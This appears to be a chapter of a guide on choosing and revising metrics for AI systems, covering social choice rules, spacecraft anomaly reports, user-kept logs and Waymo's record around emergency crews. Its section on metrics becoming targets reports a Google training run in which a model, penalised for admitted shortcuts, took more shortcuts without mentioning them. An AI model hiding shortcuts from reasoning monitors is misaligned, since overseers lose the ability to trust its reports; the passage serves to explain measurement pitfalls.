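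An explicit rule doesn't help if the judge scores the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues tested models on 23 pairs of open-ended answers for which all four human raters had found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments, and three open-weight models did so more often. Each time, the model had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which contained no conflict. It is safer to check the model's scores on each criterion against people's and have a short program apply the rule.

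### Whose scores go into the formula

It matters whose scores the evaluator uses, even when all the scores come from people. The 23 pairs came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people rate each pair of answers on the three criteria and also say which answer they prefer overall. Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to each person's own ratings and compared the result with that person's overall preference. They then repeated the comparison, replacing the person's ratings with the average of the other three people's.

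Across the same 2,707 comparisons, disagreement rose from 16 cases (0.6%) to 780 (28.8%). Substituting one other person's ratings had much the same effect on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the increase. The 0.6% probably understates the disagreement, since someone who has just rated an answer better on every criterion is likely to prefer it overall. Even so, 28.8% is high given that the researchers applied the rule without error.

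A single average score can misrepresent applicants even when the operator uses applicants' own weights. If recruiters rate a chatbot answer as respectful and disabled applicants do not, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement before any weights are applied. The operator should calculate the result separately from each group's scores and check whether the top-ranked option changes. Metrics that do not depend on a rater's opinion, such as minutes saved, need only one set of scores.

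*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation when testing autonomous systems such as rescue drones. One statistical model predicts measurable results, such as fire damage, and another estimates how much stakeholders value them. In the experiments, however, GPT-4o stood in for the stakeholders, choosing between two results at a time based on a written description of their preferences.

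### Voting and Arrow's theorem

The operator could avoid weights by holding a vote. If A and B were the only options, a majority vote would work, provided everyone accepted how many votes each group had. But the operator could also buy no tool. Suppose the groups rank the three options as follows:

- Managers: A, then B, then no tool.
- Applicants: B, then no tool, then A.
- Recruiters: no tool, then A, then B. They would rather manage without, but if they must use a tool, they want the one that saves more time.

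Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to no tool, and two prefer no tool to A. Whichever option the operator picks, a majority would prefer another. If the operator holds the vote in two rounds, the option that enters in the second round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the options decides the result.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that the trouble extends well beyond majority votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he looked for a method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that would meet five conditions:

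- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a consistent order, with no cycles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

No method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. The last condition is controversial, and some popular methods do not meet it. Many sets of rankings contain no cycle, so the theorem does not mean that every vote will go wrong.

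Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only rankings, which omit how strongly people feel and who is worse off. He left this information out because he did not think one person's satisfaction could be meaningfully added to another's. According to the encyclopedia's entry on social choice, Arrow's conditions can be satisfied if levels, units or zero points can be compared between people. Minimums, weighted sums and the worst-off rule each use one of these comparisons, so they can avoid Arrow's result, but somebody has to justify the comparison. It is easier to justify comparing resources, such as hours of work or access to a job, than comparing how people feel.

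People may also misreport what they want. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that any rule that always picks a single winner, and can pick at least three different options, either lets one person dictate the result or sometimes rewards a false ranking. People can misreport weights too. For example, managers who expect the operator to average everyone's weights could claim to care only about time. When stakeholders are choosing a number, such as a minimum score, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the median of their proposals, since one extreme figure has little effect on it.

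### Protecting a minority from the vote

A majority can also approve an option that a smaller group finds intolerable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes three grounds for blocking an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

For the second ground, each group gets a veto in proportion to its size. Suppose a panel of ten people considers four versions of the hiring tool, and three of them represent disabled applicants. Those three are 30% of the panel, so they can block a version that they all find unacceptable and all rank last, because one version is only 25% of the options. Two members could not block it, because they are only 20% of the panel. A refined rule divides the group's size by the number of people who approve the option instead of by the size of the panel. Two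 objectors could then block a version that only seven of the ten approve, since 2/7 is about 29%.

The researchers tested such rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark some as unacceptable. In 50 cases, accepting every response with at least 50% approval let through one that a minority should have been able to block, while the simple veto accepted a response that fewer than half the people approved in 52 cases. The refined rule avoided both problems, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do. The experiment is useful mainly because it shows that majorities and minorities conflict in real opinions about AI outputs. It assumes that people answer honestly, and it doesn't settle who should be on the panel.

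### Counting how often a system ignores people

Social choice theory can also supply metrics for the AI system itself. Bachmann and colleagues propose treating a deployed system as a voting rule that takes a request and several stakeholders' stated preferences and produces one output. An evaluator can test the system against the conditions that social choice theory applies to voting rules. They suggest counting how often the system fails such a condition, because an AI system will rarely satisfy one every time.

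Under the *participation* condition, stating a preference should never leave a stakeholder with a worse result than staying silent. Suppose the rail operator's chatbot is given written instructions from recruiters, applicants and the trade union. The evaluator asks it 500 questions with all three sets of instructions, then asks them again without the applicants' set. If applicants prefer the second answer in 40 cases, the chatbot has violated participation on 8% of the questions. Since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, the evaluator should also ask the questions twice with identical instructions to see how much of the 8% is due to chance.

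Another test compares the answer based on all the groups' preferences with an answer that ignores them. If every group likes the second answer at least as much as the first, and at least one group likes it more, consulting the groups has made the result worse.

A good score on one condition can mean little by itself. For example, *anonymity* requires the system to treat all stakeholders alike, so a chatbot that ignores everyone passes. It would also pass the participation test, apart from chance differences. Bachmann and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether stakeholders have any real influence, and whether the system disregards the same group over a long series of decisions. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not measure any system. The counts would also depend heavily on which requests the evaluator chose.

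### WeBuildAI: letting models of people vote

An early project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), put several of these ideas into practice with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to charities. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and volunteers drove it there. Staff wanted help with the workload and a fairer distribution, since 20% of recipients were getting 70% of the donations. But sending food to needier areas could mean longer drives.

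Over a year, the researchers built 23 models of stakeholders' preferences. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and software learned a model from their choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who later compared both, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rules. The two methods sometimes produced different priorities from the same person. One staff member emphasised poverty and income when writing rules, but travel time when choosing between pairs, a task that reminded her of daily operations. An evaluator who asks for weights in only one way could easily mistake the effect of the method for a stakeholder's settled view.

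For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and the system combined the rankings using the Borda rule. With *m* options, the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. If one model ranks three recipients *a*, *b*, *c* and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*, then *b* wins with three points, *a* has two and *c* has one.

The Borda count violates Arrow's last condition, which a vendor could exploit. Suppose three of five voters prefer version A of the hiring tool to version B, so A wins. The vendor then adds a version C. The three voters rank C last, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. B now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

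The groups did not have equal votes. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought that influence should depend on a group's role, and the researchers averaged the shares they proposed:

| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

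Each member of staff therefore had about five times as much influence as a recipient organisation. Participants justified this on the grounds that staff knew the whole operation, and even donors thought donors should have the least say. That argument could be weak in other settings. For example, the rail operator's managers also know the whole operation, but applicants bear harms that managers never see.

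Lee and colleagues ran the combined system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the staff. The system sent the typical donation to an area with a higher poverty rate (a median of 21.6%, against 18.3% for staff) and over a shorter distance (5.5 miles, against 6.15). It also spread donations more evenly. The feared conflict between need and distance therefore came partly from how staff had been choosing, often out of convenience or habit. However, this was a simulation. It applied some practical limits, such as opening hours, but charities had no chance to turn a donation down.

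Participants said that taking part made the system seem fairer, and they liked having a person make the final choice from its top twelve suggestions. Seeing each other's models reassured some participants that everyone cared about need, but one volunteer trusted the organisation less after learning that its staff gave little weight to the factors she considered most important.

The people who would eat the donated food had no votes in *WeBuildAI*. The researchers reasoned that these recipients generally did not know how the donations reached them, and the organisation had no contact details for them, so charity staff represented them and held their 24% share of the vote. Similarly, a vote among managers, recruiters and applicants would give no weight to passengers unless somebody added them to the list before dividing up the votes.

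## Revising the metrics after deployment

If the rail operator overlooks passengers when it chooses its metrics, it may not notice the omission until a new controller mishandles an emergency. Smaller incidents will reveal other gaps, as when an applicant complains or a recruiter mentions that the tool did something odd. Spacecraft engineers keep records of such surprises, which show how often one leads to a new requirement.

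### Surprises on eight spacecraft projects

Lutz's 1993 study stopped at the testing stage, but Lutz and Mikulski also studied JPL anomaly reports from after launch. They had 463 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and nearly 200 reports of critical anomalies from seven launched spacecraft. Engineers resolved 218 of the test reports by changing the flight software, and 46 of those (21%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. For critical anomalies after launch, the figure was 11 of 44 (25%).

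The test reports covered problems of every severity on one project, while the later reports covered only critical problems on seven others, so the two percentages do not show that gaps became more common after launch.

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski traced seven of the 11 new requirements that arose after launch to rare events, such as debris that temporarily kept a spacecraft from determining its position. The other four compensated for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits. The earlier requirements had rarely been wrong, but nobody had foreseen these situations. Lutz and Mikulski find it hard to see how better work during development could have prevented such changes, though they still recommend thorough hazard analysis. Evaluators should therefore expect new concerns to emerge even after careful interviews.

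Changing the software was one of four ways in which engineers dealt with what they had discovered:

| What the report revealed | Response | Reports in testing | Critical reports after launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new requirement | Change the software | 46 | 11 | A component must wait for a motor to finish its first move |
| A new requirement | Change the operating procedure | 3 | 7 | Operators must not send two streams of data at once |
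| A misunderstanding | Improve the documentation | 5 | 3 | Testers assumed that some heaters would stay off during a change of mode |
| A misunderstanding | Change nothing | 26 | 4 | "Deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover, and "stow" meant opening it |

Lutz and Mikulski write in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* that they each classified every report separately and then discussed any differences.

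In the last two rows, the software was right and a person was surprised. Many teams would close such a report as a false alarm. At JPL, operators of spacecraft in flight fill in an Incident/Surprise/Anomaly report whenever a system behaves differently from what they expected, and also for near misses.

In one of the test reports, a tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off, expecting the unit to reject them. It carried them out when it restarted, as the specification required. The tester had misunderstood the specification, but an operator could easily make the same mistake in flight, with much worse results. Lutz and Mikulski therefore want engineers to correct such misunderstandings during testing, through better documentation or training. They do not settle whether uncorrected misunderstandings recur in flight, and they note that no project has volunteered to test this.

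### A procedure for evaluators

Lutz and Mikulski's guidelines are for software teams, but an evaluator can adapt them. For the rail operator, the procedure might be:

1. **Collect surprises and near misses as well as failures.** A near miss might be an applicant who ranked near the top but turned out at interview to have no experience of disruption.
2. **Set aside whatever the metrics already count.** If a recruiter accepts a wrong ranking and the over-reliance metric registers it, the metric is working.
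3. **Classify the remaining reports** as a missing concern, a bad definition or a misunderstanding.
4. **Fix the cause, preferably in the system.** Recruiters may ignore a rule against reading the chatbot's summary before the application. It is safer for the software to hide the summary until they have opened the application.
5. **Record the decision.** The entry should give the old and new wording, the report that prompted the change, who approved it and how it affected the scores. Rejected proposals belong in the record too, because the same complaint may come back.
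6. **Look for the same problem elsewhere.** Other regions use the tool, and other companies may have bought it.

Step 3 determines what happens to the metric:

| Classification | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concern | Applicants with foreign safety certificates rank low because the tool cannot read the certificates | Interview some of those applicants, then add a metric |
| Bad definition | The operator counts an application as read if a recruiter opened it, even for three seconds | Redefine "read" and test the new definition |
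| Misunderstanding | A hiring manager takes a score of 80 to mean an 80% chance of doing the job well, when it means the applicant outranked 80% of the others | Keep the metric and relabel the score |

A single report can reveal a concern that the metrics miss, but the evaluator still has to measure how common the problem is, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in where the applicant's certificate comes from.

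People will disagree about the classification, and some have an interest in the outcome. The vendor, for example, benefits if every complaint is called a misunderstanding. Two people should therefore classify each report separately, as Lutz and Mikulski did, and neither should work for the vendor. If five managers misread the score in the same way, the operator should treat the label as the problem.

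### Logs that users keep

Most users of AI systems have only a thumbs-up button for feedback, unlike JPL's operators, who have a form for reporting surprises. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a free browser extension that lets a community keep its own log. After a conversation with ChatGPT, the user describes the conversation and its purpose, explains how it went, rates it from 1 to 5 and links to the transcript. Users can later review or delete their submissions.

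In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports, of which 194 had a usable transcript. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 45 of these 194 conversations (23%) failed in some way. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating showed that it had not met its goal. In the most common kind of failure, the model answered a different question from the one the student meant. One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up messages, but wrote that the answers were wrong about 10% of the time, which neither the rating nor the transcript would have shown.

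Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of engagement could be counting some failures as successes. The follow-ups may not have caused the failures, since harder tasks probably need more messages and fail more often. A recruiter at the rail operator who asks the chatbot nine questions about one applicant may find it very useful or may be unable to get a clear answer.

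Participants chose which conversations to report, and the researchers had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so the 23% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students. Ojewale and colleagues suggest collecting a random sample alongside the voluntary reports and comparing the failure rates.

The researchers also admit that the trial fell short of their own ideal, because they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves. Students could describe a failure in their own words, but they did not decide what to count. Another community can rewrite the form, but it would still need the authority to act on what it finds.

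Such a log would suit recruiters, who see the tool's output. A rejected applicant sees only a letter, so the operator would have to put a link to a reporting form in the letter. The operator could also phone a random sample of applicants who don't use the link.

### Waymo and the emergency services

Even a good metric can miss what another group cares about. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

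That same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". In one of the incidents behind the ban, on 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had involved no injuries or collisions. The company had already paused freeway rides once that year over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

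Waymo and the DMV could both be right, because a car that drives into a closed lane without hitting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, even if it nearly hits a road worker.

#### What San Francisco asked for

Emergency services had been asking for other measurements for years. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (August 2023) counted almost 600 reported unexpected stops by driverless cars, probably a fraction of the total. Waymo and Cruise did not disclose how many stops had obstructed emergency crews. The fire department had itself logged about 50 such cases in 2023.

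The city's transport agency, SFMTA, told the state that the required documentation was too poor for anyone to judge the overall effect. Both companies objected to collecting new data. When the state still allowed Waymo to start a commercial service, SFMTA and two other city bodies asked for a rehearing, partly because Waymo was not required to report incidents of "street interference".

In June 2025 the agency wrote to the DMV again, together with the police and fire departments. In that letter, SFMTA (2025) made several requests about measurement:

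- A new state law gave emergency crews the right to reach a person at the company within 30 seconds. The draft rules did not require companies to report how often they met this standard, and the city wanted similar safeguards to those for the cars' other communication links.
- The DMV should keep publishing reports on immobilised cars and add their locations.
- Companies should report miles driven for each county and large city.
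- Companies had to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that their cars are safe, but the draft set no metrics or thresholds for it.

Six months later, on 20 December, a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco's streets. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) contains several counts from that day:

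| What somebody counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars that stalled for more than two minutes (one car can count several times) | 1,593 |
| Stalls that needed a person to retrieve the car | Up to 64 |
| Incidents involving driverless cars that the city identified from calls and staff reports | 42 |
| Incidents in fire department dispatch records in which a Waymo car hindered crews | 3 |

Read alone, the last row suggests that the evening went fairly well, while the first suggests that the city came to a standstill. The agency believes that its counts are too low because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. Complaint logs can therefore be least complete when problems are worst. Similarly, the rail operator's recruiters will have the least time to record doubts about rankings on the mornings when they are most likely to accept those rankings unread.

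Waymo volunteered the total number of stalls and the share that ended without manual retrieval. It claimed confidentiality for the details it gave the state, so San Francisco did not know where the cars had stopped or for how long. The city asked the state to make the number, duration and location of such stops available to local authorities.

#### Whether any metric covered it

None of the figures San Francisco could obtain showed how often driverless cars delayed emergency crews, or by how much. The DMV published reports on immobilised cars, but these lacked the locations the city needed to link a stopped car to a delayed ambulance.

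The state adopted some of the standards. Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (April 2026), companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an electronic order. They must also report immobilisations, system failures and hard braking, though some of the rules take effect later. The announcement does not list response times among the new metrics.

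In a July letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, said it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. It cited cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. It also rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

Early in 2026, San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's planned expansion, partly because stalled cars could block buses and trolley tracks. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion and ruled this concern out of scope. The commission's staff were reviewing a plan for passengers' safety, and the DMV is responsible for how the cars behave on the road. This division of work is reasonable, but it meant the transit agency had taken a practical concern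 to people who could not act on it. Twenty-nine other organisations and individuals supported the expansion, including groups for blind people and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, often citing better access or fewer crashes.

The metrics that San Francisco wanted would not have covered every concern either. A car that drives through a construction closure has not stalled, so a count of stalled cars would not include it. That concern needs its own metric, such as entries into closed areas per million miles.

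Injury crashes may still be the most important thing to measure. A large reduction in them could easily outweigh some delayed ambulances, but nobody can make that comparison without counting the delays. The two harms may also be connected, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure would probably crash less and block more streets. Waymo's figures do not show whether this happened, which is a good reason to publish both counts together.

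### When a metric becomes a target

If California started publishing how quickly each company answers emergency calls, a company could answer every call within 30 seconds by hiring people who cannot move a car. The metric would improve, but ambulances would wait as long as before.

This can happen to most metrics once people have a reason to improve the number. An evaluator picks an indicator because it usually accompanies the construct. But a reward or penalty applies to the indicator alone, so it encourages anything that improves the indicator, including behaviour that leaves the construct unchanged or makes it worse. This doesn't require any intent to cheat, since a manager may just keep whichever change in procedure improved last month's figure.

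The same problem arises when developers train AI models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

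Judging the model by its admissions would have shown a big improvement, partly because the model had stopped admitting what it did. The penalty also made the model's reasoning less useful as evidence of what it was doing. Google cites this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was a single training run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

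The rail operator could make the same mistake with its recruiters. Suppose they tick a box whenever they accept a ranking without reading the application, and they tick it for 30% of applications. Managers then start disciplining recruiters for ticking it, and the figure drops to 10%. Recruiters may be reading more applications, or they may be leaving the box unticked when they don't read them. The operator can find out only from evidence that the threat of discipline hasn't distorted, such as a blind re-test with planted errors.

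The operator can protect its metrics in several ways:

- **Keep reporting separate from punishment.** People who report their own mistakes and near misses need to know that managers will not count the reports against them. A target for fewer complaints is especially harmful, because the easiest way to meet it is to make complaining harder.
- **Hold some measurements back.** The vendor should not know which applications contain planted errors, and the evaluator should replace them regularly.
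- **Pair each target with a metric that would get worse if somebody gamed it.** For emergency calls, that could be the time until the car moves. For overrides, it could be the share of correct rankings that recruiters reject.
- **Repeat the validity tests.** A metric that matched experts' judgement before the operator attached a bonus to it may no longer do so a year later.

It is better to keep the target and expect to replace the metric than to set no targets at all. Without targets, the operator would avoid the problem but would have no pass mark and no way to hold the vendor to its promises.

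### What a revision costs

Every change to a metric makes it harder to tell whether the system is improving. As discussed earlier, people's criteria can shift while they grade. The same problem can occur over years, when each annual report uses a slightly different definition.

Suppose the over-reliance metric at first covers only the applications that recruiters open. In the first year, they open 50 wrongly ranked applications and accept the ranking for 10 of them. In the second year, they open 60 and accept the ranking for 9. The evaluator then expands the metric to include wrongly ranked applications that nobody opened, and counts all of them as accepted. There were 40 of these in the second year.

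| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 10/50 = 20% | 9/60 = 15% |
| New definition | Unknown | 49/100 = 49% |

A report that measured each year only by the definition in use that year would show over-reliance rising from 20% to 49%, even though it fell under the old definition.

Scaling the first year's old figure does not give a reliable figure under the new definition, because the ratio between the two may have been different that year. In the second year, the new figure is about 3.3 times the old one. Applying that ratio to the first year gives about 65%, which would mean that over-reliance fell under both definitions. If there were 70 unopened applications with wrong rankings in the first year, the true figure was 80/120, or 67%, and the estimate is close. If there were only 5, it was 15/55, or 27%, and over-reliance under the new definition has nearly doubled.

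The only reliable solution is to score the first year's applications again, which the operator can't do if it promised to delete applications after 30 days. It could instead keep a fixed set of old test applications, with the applicants' consent, and have recruiters grade some of them every year. These would have to be new recruiters, since the others might remember the earlier grades.

How much comparability is lost depends on the type of revision. Adding a metric for a missing concern leaves the existing series intact, so the operator should do it as soon as somebody notices the gap. Redefining a metric breaks its series, so the evaluator should calculate both versions for at least one full recruitment round and mark the break in every chart. Correcting a misunderstanding usually requires no change to the metric. If a metric misses a danger to passengers because of how it is defined, the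 operator should change the definition at once and accept the break. It can save less urgent changes for a fixed date each year.

A trend can also mislead when the metric stays the same but the amount of use changes. Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the city of Austin has documented 230 issues with self-driving cars. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that officials from Austin and San Francisco told federal regulators that Waymo's behaviour around emergencies had got worse. They may well be right, but a growing count of incidents would not prove it, because the service has also expanded. If incidents doubled while miles driven tripled, the rate per mile would have fallen by a third. Emergency crews would still face twice as many incidents, so both the count and the rate matter. San Francisco requested figures for miles driven in each county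 and large city, which would have made it possible to calculate the rate.

Revisions also give people a chance to move the pass mark. A vendor whose tool has just failed at 40 points will object to the definition, and some of its objections may be valid. The operator should consider them, but let the failure stand until the tool passes a new test. As with the first pass mark, the operator should set the new one before anyone calculates a score under the new definition, and the people affected should have a say in it, but the vendor should not have a vote.
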